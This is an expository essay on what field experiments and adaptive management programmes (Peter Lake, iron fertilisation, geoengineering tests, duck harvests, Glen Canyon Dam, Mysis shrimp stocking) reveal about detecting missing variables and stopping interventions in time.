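Peter Lake and Paul Lake in northern Michigan were a single hourglass-shaped lake until an earthen dike divided them for scientific experiments. Peter covers 2.7 hectares and Paul 1.7. Water flows from Paul into Peter (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019, *Time scale of resilience loss*), so researchers can change Peter without affecting Paul, which serves as a reference lake with the same weather.

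In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tried to force a regime shift in Peter Lake while watching for the slower recovery and wider fluctuations that theory predicts. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass to prey on them. The team added 12 bass in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 more that July. These fish set off a burst of breeding, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,300 young bass. A year later, Peter Lake resembled bass-dominated Paul Lake in its numbers of small fish, zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) and chlorophyll.

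During the three summers, the team sampled both lakes daily, and floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes. For each day, the researchers calculated variance, autocorrelation and other statistics over the previous 28 days. In July 2009, more than a year before the food web finished changing, the autocorrelation in Peter Lake was close to one, meaning disturbances were hardly fading. The data from Paul Lake showed no sign of a shared shock, such as unusual weather, that could have produced the signals.

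Carpenter and colleagues did not know the exact mechanism of the shift, so warning signals may also help with unknown failure modes. But they knew what to expect from earlier experiments in these lakes and a model fitted to Peter Lake, and they chose chlorophyll because it responds strongly to changes in the food web. Most of the signals came from the chlorophyll record of one lake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The signals also appeared when the shift was already under way, and the team had not designed the experiment to test whether it could still be reversed.

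### Stopping in time

Pace and colleagues (2017), in *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings*, tested whether a bloom could be reversed. In 2015 they gradually fertilised Peter Lake, left Paul Lake alone and fertilised a third lake continuously. They stopped fertilising Peter Lake when warning statistics crossed boundaries set in advance. Because this stopping rule was based on changes in the lake's fluctuations, it could take effect before a full bloom.

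The team began fertilising on 1 June. Batt and colleagues report a dose of 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day, which comes to about 80 grams a day for the whole lake. The team stopped on 29 June, after adding a little over 2 kilograms. Algae growth in Peter quickly declined and the lake came to resemble Paul again, while the third lake developed a large bloom. The University of Virginia, where Pace works, reports that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

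Several conditions made this possible:

- Sensors took readings every five minutes, so the researchers could detect a change in the fluctuations within weeks.
- The researchers could compare Peter with a lake that received no nutrients and with one where the nutrients never stopped.
- They knew what was driving the change, because they were adding it themselves.
- They could stop adding nutrients in a day, and the algae responded quickly.

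Few large interventions meet all these conditions. Operators of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would know the driver, but the particles would keep acting for about a year after a stop, and there is no untreated Earth to compare with. The need for frequent data may be less of an obstacle. Batt and colleagues found that autocorrelation gave a similar warning with five-minute readings and coarser data. But in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter considers intense, continuous monitoring essential and doubts that it is practical for every threatened ecosystem.

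Managers who misidentify the cause of a problem may stop the wrong thing. At Canada's Experimental Lakes Area, researchers spent years reducing the nitrogen they added to a lake and added none from 1990 to 2013, but algal blooms continued to cover the lake, according to ScienceDaily's *Reducing how much nitrogen enters a lake has little impact* (2017).

The bloom in Peter Lake was also a relatively easy change to reverse. Batt and colleagues compare it to a shift from a steady state to regular oscillations. They distinguish this from the shift that occurs when a lake's sediment starts releasing large amounts of phosphorus. Four weeks of fertilising had probably stored little phosphorus in Peter Lake's sediment. The experiment is good evidence that people can halt a bloom as it starts, but it did not test whether they can restore a lake with hysteresis.

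### Other lakes, other years

Warning signals have been fairly reliable in further experiments. Buelo, Pace and Carpenter combined several experiments, with and without added nutrients, and found that signals based on changes over time gave correct alarms more often than false ones. Signals based on differences between parts of a lake were less reliable. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, detected these spatial signals before one bloom and not in the reference lake. In the bloom that Buelo and colleagues studied, the spatial signals varied greatly from day to day and overlapped with those of the reference lake.

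Peter Lake can still surprise the people who study it. *A Case of the Blues* (Szydlowski, 2025) describes how a team dyed the lake blue in 2024 to study resilience to algal blooms. The dye should have deprived the algae of light, but the water still turned green after the team added fertiliser. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the researchers suspect that repeated rain flushed the dye out.

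A threshold measured at one site may not be safe at another. *A whole-ecosystem experiment reveals flow-induced shifts in a stream community* describes a stream in the tropical Andes from which researchers diverted between 20% and 90% of the water. Cyanobacteria on the stream bed increased greatly once the flow had dropped by 60%. In a survey of other streams in the region, with more than 1,450 measurements, the threshold was 40–50%. A water agency that relied on the experiment alone and allowed diversions of up to 55% would have exceeded the threshold in those other streams.

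### Fertilising the ocean with iron

Algae in large parts of the ocean have plenty of nitrate and phosphate but too little iron. Adding iron makes them bloom, and some scientists have proposed doing this to store carbon. For long-term storage, the carbon has to sink past the permanent thermocline, the boundary between the upper ocean and the deep.

Boyd and colleagues (2007) reviewed 12 trials in *Mesoscale Iron Enrichment Experiments 1993–2005*. They concluded that iron controls how blooms develop and so affects the cycles of carbon, nitrogen, silicon and sulphur. They also warned that some results may not extend to whole regions and seasons, because iron reaches the water differently in an experiment than in nature.

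Ocean iron fertilization trials have had very different effects on how much carbon sinks. In EIFEX, a 2004 trial in a Southern Ocean eddy, a substantial share of the bloom's carbon sank to the deep-sea floor. In LOHAFEX, a 2009 trial in low-silicon waters of the same ocean, the bloom did not increase the amount of sinking carbon.

*Iron fertilization enhanced net community production but not downward particle flux* (Martin, Rutgers van der Loeff and colleagues, 2013) describes the LOHAFEX experiment. The researchers spread two tonnes of dissolved iron from a ship over 300 square kilometres in the core of an eddy, and added another two tonnes 18 days later. Each dose was less than 7 milligrams per square metre. For 39 days they compared this patch with untreated water in the same eddy.

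Chlorophyll in the patch roughly doubled, but diatoms made up less than 10% of the algae by mass because the silicic acid they need to build their shells was so scarce. Diatoms often carry carbon downwards when their blooms collapse. Small crustaceans called copepods grazed heavily on the bloom. Over the first 30 days, the patch produced an average of 21 millimoles of carbon per square metre per day, net of what its organisms used up. About 6 millimoles sank past 100 metres, much the same as in untreated water, and only about 1 reached traps at 200 to 450 metres. Martin and colleagues attribute the lack of extra sinking carbon to the shortage of silicon and to animals that feed on sinking particles.

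Martin and colleagues could not separate these two causes. More carbon may also have sunk after the ship left, although they expect grazing would have kept the amount small. Mixing may have diluted the centre of the patch to a fifth of its original strength by the end of the experiment. In a fertilised area a thousand kilometres wide, most of the water would be far from any edge and would mix much less with untreated water. They do not conclude that iron fertilisation would fail throughout the Southern Ocean.

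An AI system trained on the earlier trials would have had little chance of predicting this result, because silicic acid could easily have looked irrelevant in their data. Martin and colleagues count only two trials that took place in silicon-poor water. In one, the diatoms apparently had enough silicon anyway, and in the other nobody measured sinking carbon.

A trial on a patch of 300 square kilometres also cannot show how fertilisation would affect distant seas. The model in *Diatom physiology controls silicic-acid leakage in response to iron fertilization* suggests that fertilising the Southern Ocean with iron could either increase or reduce the silicic acid flowing towards the tropics. An increase would favour diatoms in subtropical waters. Which occurs depends on how sharply diatoms reduce their use of silicon, relative to phosphorus, when they get more iron. Researchers could measure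 that change in a small trial, but they would still need a model to predict the effects on plankton thousands of kilometres away.

### The dispute over testing SRM

In 2010, the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argued that nobody can test the climate's response to stratospheric aerosol injection without fully deploying it. One of their reasons was that a small test can't show how large the particles would grow in a continuing programme. An aircraft can release sulphur into clean air, and instruments can follow the droplets for minutes or hours. In a continuing programme, however, new sulphur would enter air that already contained particles and make many of them grow. Larger particles cool the planet less effectively, so operators would have to inject more sulphur to get the same cooling. Testing this growth requires an existing aerosol cloud, which nobody can confine to one place.

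A sulphur dioxide trial large enough to have a measurable effect would also be large enough to do serious harm. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo released about 20 million tonnes of the gas and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 released about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes, and scientists could not distinguish any effect from natural variation. Simulations suggested that releasing 5 million tonnes a year would cool the planet but could also weaken summer rains in Africa and Asia, on which more than 2 billion people depend. Martin Bunzl, a philosopher on the team, contrasts such a trial with testing a vaccine on one person. "You can't build a scale model of the atmosphere," he says in The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is 'Untested and Untestable'*.

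MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied with a calculation of how long a weaker test would take. They varied the strength of the sun in a climate model and compared the response with natural variability:

error = 1 / (s × u × √N)

The error is the typical uncertainty in the measured effect, as a fraction of that effect. N is the length of the test in years, and u is the strength of the intervention in watts per square metre. The signal-to-noise ratio s compares the effect of 1 watt per square metre with one year's natural variability. It is 0.83 for global temperature, 0.66 for rainfall over all land, 0.33 for temperature in India and 0.27 for rainfall in India. Solving for N gives the length of a test at 1 watt per square metre:

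| Quantity | Years for an error of 50% | Years for an error of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature in India | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall in India | 55 | 219 |

Halving the strength of a test quadruples the time needed to detect its effects. At 0.1 watts per square metre, even the rough estimate of the effect on Indian rainfall would take about 5,500 years. At 1 watt per square metre, detecting any temperature change in a single grid cell of the model, a few hundred kilometres across, would take more than 50 years in most of the world. MacMynowski and colleagues point out that changes so hard to detect are probably small. But the same difficulty means that if a drought struck during the test, nobody could confidently say whether the test had caused it.

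A shorter test would give a less precise answer. MacMynowski and colleagues calculate that a ten-year test at about 0.4 watts per square metre, a tenth of the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, could set an upper limit on how strongly the climate responds. With 90% confidence, the true response to a full-strength intervention would be no more than 1.5°C above the test's estimate. That limit is loose, since scientists then thought warming by the time carbon dioxide doubled was very likely between 1°C and 3°C.

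### What counts as a small test

A test at 1 watt per square metre is not small. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) estimates that a full programme providing about 2.5 watts per square metre would need 17 million tonnes of particles in the stratosphere and about 2,000 aircraft. At the same ratio, the test would need about 7 million tonnes and 800 aircraft. In MacMynowski and colleagues' model, sustaining the test for decades would cool the planet by roughly 0.6°C, more than the 0.4°C of cooling that Parker and Irvine consider safe to end suddenly.

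MacMynowski and colleagues accept that such a test would amount to deployment below full scale. They suggest switching the cooling on and off, which would lower the average cooling and produce a repeating pattern that is easier to separate from gradual warming. But land responds faster than the ocean, so short pulses affect rainfall more strongly than steady cooling does. In their model, the change in Indian rainfall for each degree of global cooling was up to seven times as large with a two-year cycle as in the long run. Managers would therefore need a model to estimate the long-run effect from the test results. Volcanic eruptions are an imperfect guide to a permanent programme because they also cool the planet only briefly.

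The two teams disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. MacMynowski and colleagues show that scientists can learn something about the climate's response without a full-strength test, which weakens the argument about weather. They do not address the argument about particles, because their simulations dimmed the sun directly instead of adding particles. *From Particles to Policy* confirms that the size of sulphate particles depends on the aerosol already in the air. Solid particles made on the ground would avoid part of this problem, though they might still clump together.

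### Telling one strategy from another

Operators would also need to know whether a particular way of injecting particles was having the regional effects they expected. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, asked how soon observers could distinguish five strategies by looking only at the climate. The simulated programmes all began in 2035 and injected particles at different latitudes, but each lowered global warming from about 1.5°C to 1.0°C over ten years and then held it there.

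Petchetti and Visioni had three simulations of each strategy. They trained a simple machine-learning classifier on two of the three, then tested whether it could identify the strategy from yearly averages in the third. The data covered temperature and rainfall in nine regions, global averages and polar sea ice. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the classifier's accuracy peaked at 87%. It could first reliably tell the strategies apart between 2043 and 2049, or 8 to 14 years after the start, depending on which data it used.

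Global temperature was almost useless for telling the strategies apart, because they were all designed to produce the same temperature. No single measurement in a single region distinguished them nearly as well as all the measurements together. Operators who watched a few familiar indicators could therefore miss a difference that a broad set of measurements would reveal.

Easier questions take less time to answer. Petchetti and Visioni cite Labe and colleagues, who found that after about five years a classifier could detect, almost without error, whether one SAI programme was running. Dong and colleagues could distinguish uncoordinated injections at seven latitudes within about two years. These programmes were not all adjusted to reach the same temperature, so their climates differed more.

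All of these dates come from simulations. Petchetti and Visioni used a single climate model with few runs, and changing one setting of the classifier moved the date by up to six years. When they tested the classifier on programmes with other temperature targets, it identified one of the strategies well under stronger cooling but not reliably under weaker cooling. A cautious first stage would be even harder to identify.

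By 2043, the simulated operators have lowered the temperature by about 0.4°C and also offset eight years of further greenhouse warming. They have therefore passed Parker and Irvine's limit for a safe sudden stop at about the time the strategies first become distinguishable, which is awkward for staging. Even then, correctly classifying the strategy would not establish whether it was harming anyone.

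### What a small test can settle

Some uncertainties about SRM concern processes that happen close to where the particles enter the air. MacMynowski and colleagues mention how stratospheric particles form and stick together, and whether sea salt sprayed from a ship reaches the clouds. Researchers can study these, if imperfectly, in experiments far too small to affect the climate. Questions about the climate itself need something much larger:

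| Question | Test that could help answer it | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the equipment make particles of the right size? | One aircraft or balloon, for minutes or hours | How particles grow in air that already contains many |
| How do the particles react with nearby gases? | A small plume with instruments in it | The effect of a permanent, worldwide layer |
| How much does the planet cool? | 1 watt per square metre for about 20 years | Slow responses, such as changes in ocean currents |
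| How does rainfall in India change? | 1 watt per square metre for about 50 years | Rainfall in individual districts |
| How do forests and fisheries respond over decades? | Decades at a strength that affects them | Effects that nobody measures |

The table shows a wide gap between the local questions, which can be studied with one aircraft, and the climate questions, which require hundreds. If a programme grew from one aircraft to 50, each step would test the equipment and the organisation but add almost nothing to knowledge of rainfall. A rule that permits the next step when no harm has appeared would allow all of these steps.

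Better instruments would solve only part of the problem. *From Particles to Policy* proposes tagging particles so that inspectors could tell who had released them, since winds soon mix particles from different sources. Tags would help if several countries ran tests at once, but they would not help anyone work out whose particles had changed the rain, because natural variation in the weather obscures the effect.

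Ecologists can study some slow effects without altering the stratosphere, for example by putting shelters over forest plots for ten years to imitate drier conditions. These experiments are local and can be stopped, and the sheltered plots are easy to compare with untreated ones. However, a sheltered plot keeps receiving seeds, insects and birds from the healthy forest around it, which would not happen if the forest dried out across a whole region.

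## Management programmes designed to learn

Managers of fisheries, rivers and wildlife often have to act before they understand the system they manage. Adaptive management means managing a natural system so that each action also tests beliefs about how the system works. The ecologists C. S. Holling, Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn developed the idea in the 1970s. Walters and Hilborn worked on fishing quotas, and Holling's 1978 book *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* applied the approach to environmental decisions in general.

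Managers begin by writing down rival models of the system and giving each a weight, the probability that it is the best of the set. They choose an action, record what each model predicts, monitor the result and then revise the weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to the observed result

Suppose two models of a fish stock have equal weights. If the catch stays the same, both predict a stock of 100 tonnes next year. If managers halve the catch, one predicts 130 tonnes and the other 105. Surveys of the stock have a typical error of 10 tonnes. If managers halved the catch and the survey found 130 tonnes, the weight of the model that predicted 130 would rise from 50% to about 96%. If they left the catch unchanged, no survey result could favour either model.

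In passive adaptive management, managers choose whatever action looks best under the current model weights and learn from the results. In the active form, they also count what they would learn as a benefit, so they may accept a smaller catch this year to find out which model is right. Passive management avoids that loss, but managers can go decades without testing the belief their choices depend on.

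### Closing parts of a trawl fishery

The clearest active experiment took place on Australia's North West Shelf. Taiwanese trawlers had fished there heavily since the early 1970s. Snappers and emperors, the most valuable fish, became scarce, while cheaper threadfin bream and lizardfish became more common. Keith Sainsbury and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, considered four explanations:

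- Each group was responding to fishing and its own numbers, independently of the other.
- Bream and lizardfish were holding back the snappers and emperors.
- Snappers and emperors had been holding back the bream and lizardfish, which increased once the trawlers removed them.
- Trawl nets were destroying the sponges and other seabed life that snappers and emperors used as habitat.

The existing records could not show whether the habitat explanation was right. If it was, fishers could catch more valuable fish by switching from trawls to traps. The government therefore divided part of the shelf into three zones. It closed one to trawling in 1985 and another in 1987, and left the third open. The staggered dates helped researchers distinguish the effect of a closure from the effect of a good year across the whole shelf.

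After about five years, snappers and emperors had increased in the zone closed first, and small seabed organisms had grown back. Both had continued to decline in the open zone. These results favoured the habitat explanation. Large sponges recovered more slowly than expected and had barely increased.

The missing variable was the cover of living things on the seabed, which ordinary fishing models left out. It was noticed because nets were bringing up far fewer sponges than in early surveys. Managers were able to respond by restricting trawling to part of the shelf while a trap fishery developed. The experiment had only three zones, and they were not assigned at random, but it tested the missing variable directly because one of the four models included it.

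### Thirty years of duck seasons

The longest-running of the four programmes sets duck-hunting rules in the United States. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes how the agency has done this since 1995. Each year it chooses from a few packages of season lengths and daily limits, mainly "restrictive", "moderate" and "liberal". Surveyors count the ducks and the prairie ponds where many of them breed, and leg bands returned by hunters show what share of the ducks they shot.

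Biologists had long disagreed about whether hunting reduces duck numbers. Hunting deaths may be additive, meaning they come on top of natural deaths, or compensatory, meaning fewer ducks die of other causes and hunting has less effect on the population. Biologists also disagreed about how strongly crowding limits breeding. Combining the two disagreements gave four models of the mid-continent mallard, the most important stock. All four started with equal weights, so each side of each disagreement began with 50%. Eight years of data went far towards settling the disagreement about crowding but did little to settle the one about hunting deaths. By 2003, the models in which crowding had a weak effect had 91% of the weight, while those with additive deaths had 58%, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2003).

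*Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (Johnson 2011) reports that growing evidence for additive deaths later made the harvest policy more conservative. The policy is a table that gives the best package for every combination of duck and pond numbers. A more conservative policy can still set the liberal package if the counts are high enough, and it usually has. *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 12*, a podcast from the conservation group Ducks Unlimited, looks back on 25 years of liberal rules.

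A programme that keeps choosing the same package of hunting rules learns little about the others. But *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests* (Johnson and Kendall, 2002) found that passive management should perform nearly as well as an optimal active approach, given the models, goals and packages available. One likely reason is that the share of ducks shot varies from year to year even under the same rules, because weather, migration and hunting effort change.

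According to Chapman and colleagues, the models at the start used the number of ponds but did not include climate change, which is gradually beginning to limit how well the method works. In 2026, mallard numbers fell to a 33-year low, although the total of 33.4 million ducks was close to the long-term average, according to Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026). Scientists quoted in Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* blame drought and lost wetlands, and say that water on the prairies affects yearly duck numbers far more than hunting does. Ducks Unlimited, which expects liberal hunting rules again in 2027–28, has an interest in that conclusion because many of its supporters are hunters. If the conclusion is right, the programme has spent three decades learning about hunting, one of the weaker influences on duck numbers.

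Shifting weights can also give a false impression of learning, because they compare models only with each other. A bad model gains weight whenever its rivals are worse. In the fish example, a survey result of 60 tonnes would be far below both forecasts, but it would raise the second model's weight to over 99.999%. *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* uses the mallard programme to illustrate this danger. It recommends adding simple "null" models that leave out the proposed mechanism, so that managers can see whether the favoured model predicts any better. This test can expose a poor set of models, but it doesn't protect managers from the forecast trap, in which the model that predicts best gives worse advice.

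### Revising the question as well as the answer

Reweighting a fixed set of models is single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, managers also revise how the decision is framed, including the objectives, the available actions and the models. Only double-loop learning can add a variable that every model in the original set lacks. Williams and Brown (2018) argue in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* that double-loop learning is at least as important as learning about the resource itself, but that researchers have made less progress on how to do it.

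The duck programme has done some of this. Managers once based its rules for the Atlantic coast entirely on eastern mallards. In 2018, they switched to four other kinds of duck, and they later created a separate procedure for the mallards. For mid-continent mallards, the agency now estimates the effects of hunting and crowding with a single model that combines several sources of data. *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests* (Johnson, Boomer and Williams, 2015) concludes that the programme has also made people much more aware of how values and attitudes to risk affect the rules.

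But managers can use the same freedom to revise a safeguard. In 2003, at the request of the regional councils that advise on hunting, the agency ruled out closing the season when there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards. In 2008 it redefined this population to exclude Alaska, and subtracting the Alaskan birds lowered the threshold to 5.25 million. Simulations showed that closed seasons would then become 70% more frequent in two of the four regions. The agency instead chose 4.75 million, which preserved the strategy's expected performance. That is a reasonable technical argument, but the agency reconsidered the threshold partly because the extra closures would have been unwelcome. A programme with a stopping rule should record the reasons for any change to the rule and have someone outside the programme approve it.

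### A river reduced to three states

Management of the Tallapoosa River in Alabama shows how much a formal model can leave out even when managers know about the missing variables. A hydropower dam had uncertain effects on the river's many species. In 2005 the dam's owner, Alabama Power, began releasing pulses of water between its usual periods of generation. Managers wanted to find the pattern of flow that would best protect wildlife while also serving recreation and power production.

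Chapman and colleagues describe nearly a decade of adaptive management there by the US Geological Survey. Researchers monitored the river every year and updated a model meant to identify the best flow. The model reduced the system to three states and four possible flow patterns, which makes 12 combinations. A programme with one decision a year could not try each combination once in nine years.

Water temperature is the clearest example of a variable that this model handled poorly. The wider programme considered seasonal temperatures, but the model combined them with several species, recreation and the dam's revenue in just three states, and all four of its actions concerned flow. Despite the monitoring, people still disagree about how to provide suitable flows and temperatures without harming recreation. The managers could change the amount and timing of releases fairly easily, but changing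 the water's temperature may require drawing it from a different depth.

### Artificial floods at Glen Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona holds back the sand that once built beaches along the Colorado River in the Grand Canyon. The adaptive management programme there has tried to restore beaches and protect native fish without giving up too much hydropower. Its best-known experiments are artificial floods, which lift sand from the riverbed and leave it on the banks.

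The original plan assumed that sand from tributaries would build up on the riverbed for years and supply an occasional flood. A week-long flood in 1996 did build beaches, but much of the sand came from the lower parts of existing sandbars. David Rubin, David Topping and colleagues reported in 2002 that normal dam releases carried most new sand away within months. Researchers discovered the missing variable, how long sand stays in the canyon, by measuring sediment before and after the flood.

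Managers responded by timing floods to follow deliveries of sand from a tributary, the Paria River, and have used a formal procedure since 2012. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* lists floods in November of 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2018, and in April 2023. The floods generally build up sandbars, according to the Bureau of Reclamation (2026), but the amount of sand high on the banks is falling because floods are infrequent and erosion continues. There was enough sand for another flood in autumn 2025, but the Bureau of Reclamation (2025) reports that operating constraints and a government shutdown prevented it.

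A second experiment concerned insects that fish eat. Water levels below the dam normally rise and fall with the demand for electricity, so insect eggs laid at the waterline can dry out. In the summers of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022, operators kept the flow steady at weekends. Scientists expected more midges, but midge numbers did not increase in the first three years. Caddisflies, another group of insects, became more common instead.

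The third surprise was that smallmouth bass began passing through the dam. Drought had lowered the reservoir, so warm water near the surface flowed through the turbines and carried the bass with it. These predators can breed below the dam if the river is warm enough, which threatens the humpback chub, a protected native fish. The programme's 2016 plan had no flow experiment to stop the bass, so the bureau revised it in 2024. In the summers of 2024 and 2025, operators mixed in colder water from deeper outlets, which have no turbines. Replacing the lost electricity cost $19 million in the first year and $6.5 million in the second, when operators cooled a shorter stretch of river for less time.

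Researchers found no young bass in either year. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the bureau also altered a warm side channel in 2025, crews were removing bass, and there was no untreated river for comparison. Warm water has mixed effects on the chub, since it has also helped them grow and reproduce.

### When the threshold is met and nothing happens

In 2026 the programme had a measured problem, a tested response and a written trigger. Managers would consider releasing cold water once the river's average daily temperature exceeded about 15.5°C for three days in a row. Most members of the planning team supported a release, according to the minutes in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Work Group Meeting* (2026), at an estimated cost of $24–25 million. (An AI system wrote these minutes, which carry a warning that they may contain errors.)

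The river stayed above the threshold for more than a month and reached about 21°C, but the bureau declined to release the water, according to the Associated Press' *Officials will not release cool water from Colorado River* (2026). The bureau cited the effect on electricity generation, and the reservoir was only about 23% full. Utilities said that a release would have cost them millions of dollars and that the replacement power was less likely to be renewable. The conservation group American Rivers called the cold releases the most effective defence against the bass. *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* (Walton, 2026) describes the refusal as a sign of the government's priorities for scarce water.

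The decision may have been defensible, but it shows that the trigger was advisory. Scientists and interested groups could make recommendations, but the Secretary of the Interior had the authority to decide. Managers could therefore change course on sand and, for two years, on temperature, but not when doing so conflicted strongly with power production. The refusal also allows an unplanned comparison with 2024 and 2025. If many young bass appear after the warm summer of 2026, the case for cold water will be stronger, but the chub may have been harmed by then.

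The programme's yearly budget has also fallen by about 15% to roughly $10.6 million, less than half the estimated cost of the 2026 release. The group that advises on its budget wants to protect the longest data series because researchers could not compare future experiments with past ones without that data.

### Why most programmes stall

These four programmes are unusual because they got as far as acting and measuring. *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (Walters, 2007) reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most had failed in the sense that they never carried out a management experiment. Many of the few that did had serious problems with monitoring.

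Walters blamed institutions more than science. Large experiments need more monitoring than agencies can usually pay for. Decision-makers are reluctant to admit that they don't know which policy will work, since an openly labelled experiment can fail in public. Few people are willing to do the long, hard work of organising one. Glen Canyon shows that those who organise an experiment may also lack the authority to act on its results.

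In *Adaptive Management of Biological Systems* (2013), Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, of which only 61, or less than 5%, claimed to put it into practice. Those articles described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data. Most projects were short, and even the 13 varied greatly in whether they used an explicit model, compared alternative actions or kept monitoring.

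Neither review gives a true failure rate. Agencies may run good programmes without publishing articles about them, and some of Walters's failures never tested the method. But both reviews found that people endorse adaptive management much more often than they practise it. An authority that approves a large intervention because managers will "learn and adapt" should therefore ask for the monitoring budget, the rival models and the name of the person who can change the plan.

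### Adding reinforcement learning

Chapman and colleagues propose combining adaptive management with reinforcement learning. They argue that standard methods force managers to simplify too much. The calculation becomes unmanageable as variables are added, which is why the Tallapoosa model had only three states. In Delaware Bay, the decline of horseshoe crabs had affected red knots, a type of shorebird. A proposed plan for the crabs included more species but compared only two models.

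Ten river indicators with three levels each have 59,049 possible combinations. With four flow patterns, there are 236,196, too many for any river programme to try. A learning program can train on millions of simulated decisions, and it doesn't have to choose the best model from a short list. It can also learn from historical records, although these don't show what would have happened under actions nobody took.

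Chapman and colleagues mention that this approach worked outdoors, in a program that steered high-altitude balloons over the Pacific for 39 days despite sparse wind data. But a balloon's position soon shows whether a decision was good, and a mistake risks only the balloon, whereas an ecosystem may take years to respond and may not recover.

The proposal would ease the limits on models, states and actions, but not the problem of changing conditions. Programs trained in one simulated environment often fail when that environment changes even slightly. Designers still have to decide what belongs in the simulation and what counts as success.

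Some learning programs also lack the explanations that adaptive management provides. On the North West Shelf, the experiment gave managers a reason to restrict trawling that they could explain to fishers and test elsewhere. A program that had only learned to close certain zones might have chosen the same policy without revealing that sponges mattered. Chapman and colleagues also ask who would be accountable for a bad result, and how anyone could oversee a program that keeps changing its own policy. They expect large technology companies to gain influence over decisions that governments now make.

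The fishery studies by Montealegre-Mora and colleagues have since tested learned harvest rules, but only in simulation. AI may help sooner by making monitoring cheaper. *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (Xu, Rolf and colleagues, 2023) reports that monitoring is already the most common use of AI in managing conservation areas, for example to identify animals in photographs or changes in satellite images. Cheaper monitoring would address one of Walters's three causes of failure, but not the reluctance to experiment or the lack of leadership.

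### What learning by doing needs

The North West Shelf experiment worked because researchers could compare closed and open zones. The duck programme has no untreated continent for comparison, but it has had about 30 yearly cycles of prediction and counting. A planetary intervention would have neither advantage. In the simulations by Petchetti and Visioni, observers needed 8 to 14 years to distinguish strategies for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). At that rate, 30 years would allow only two or three rounds of learning, and greenhouse gases and the programme would also change over that time.

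Learning also depends on including the right explanation among those being tested, or on noticing that none of them fits. Australian researchers could test the habitat explanation because early surveys had recorded sponges, even though fishing models did not require that data. At Glen Canyon, measurements of sand exposed a mistaken assumption that beach photographs alone would not have revealed. A planetary programme could likewise measure far more than its objective requires, starting years before the first release. Satellites and weather stations already supply much of the physical record, but records of soils, insects and ocean life are much patchier.

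The action must also be adjustable. Managers of duck hunting can shorten next year's season, and dam operators can end a controlled flood within days. Operators of a large cooling programme could adjust the dose, but they could not safely switch it off for a few years to see what happened, because the warming it had masked would return rapidly, an effect known as termination shock.

Finally, someone needs the authority to act on the results. Australia controlled the licences on the North West Shelf, and a single US agency sets the national limits for duck hunting. At Glen Canyon, one official could have ordered the cold-water releases but did not. No institution has comparable authority over the world's climate.

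## Interventions that failed through an untracked variable

Few managers deliberately test their own assumptions, so they often discover a missing variable only after it has caused damage. None of the four failures described here involved AI, but the decisions relied on data that an AI system could also have used.

### Shrimp as fish food

Opossum shrimp (*Mysis*) are one to two centimetres long and native to a few deep, cold lakes. In 1949, biologists released them into Kootenay Lake in British Columbia to feed rainbow trout. The trout benefited little, but kokanee, a landlocked salmon, grew much faster and larger. *Shrimp Stocking, Salmon Collapse, and Eagle Displacement* (Spencer, McClelland and Stanford, 1991) reports that managers then stocked more than 100 other lakes, mainly to help kokanee.

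The missing variable was the depth of the shrimp during the day. Kokanee feed mostly by daylight in the top 30 metres. The shrimp stay near the bottom until dark, then swim up to eat zooplankton, which kokanee also eat. In most lakes the shrimp therefore competed with the kokanee instead of feeding them. Kootenay was an exception because currents swept shrimp into a shallow bay, where they had no deep water to hide in.

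Montana's wildlife agency put shrimp into three lakes upstream of Flathead Lake between 1968 and 1975. The shrimp drifted down and appeared in Flathead in 1981. Spencer and colleagues recorded what followed there and along McDonald Creek, where the lake's kokanee spawned:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cladocerans (a favourite food of kokanee) per litre | 2.8 (1972–73) | 0.35 (1988) |
| Kokanee spawning in the creek, peak count | 26,000–118,000 (1979–85) | 50 (1989) |
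| Kokanee caught by anglers in a year | Often over 100,000 (to 1985) | None reported (1988–89) |
| Bald eagles at the creek, peak count | 639 (1981) | 25 (1989) |

Dams and heavy fishing had also strained the kokanee population, but it had withstood the dams for more than 35 years. Anglers' catches gave almost no warning, since they stayed high until about two years before the collapse. Earlier evidence came from Lake Tahoe, which managers had also stocked with shrimp. In 1975, the year of the last release above Flathead, researchers described the decline of a major cladoceran there.

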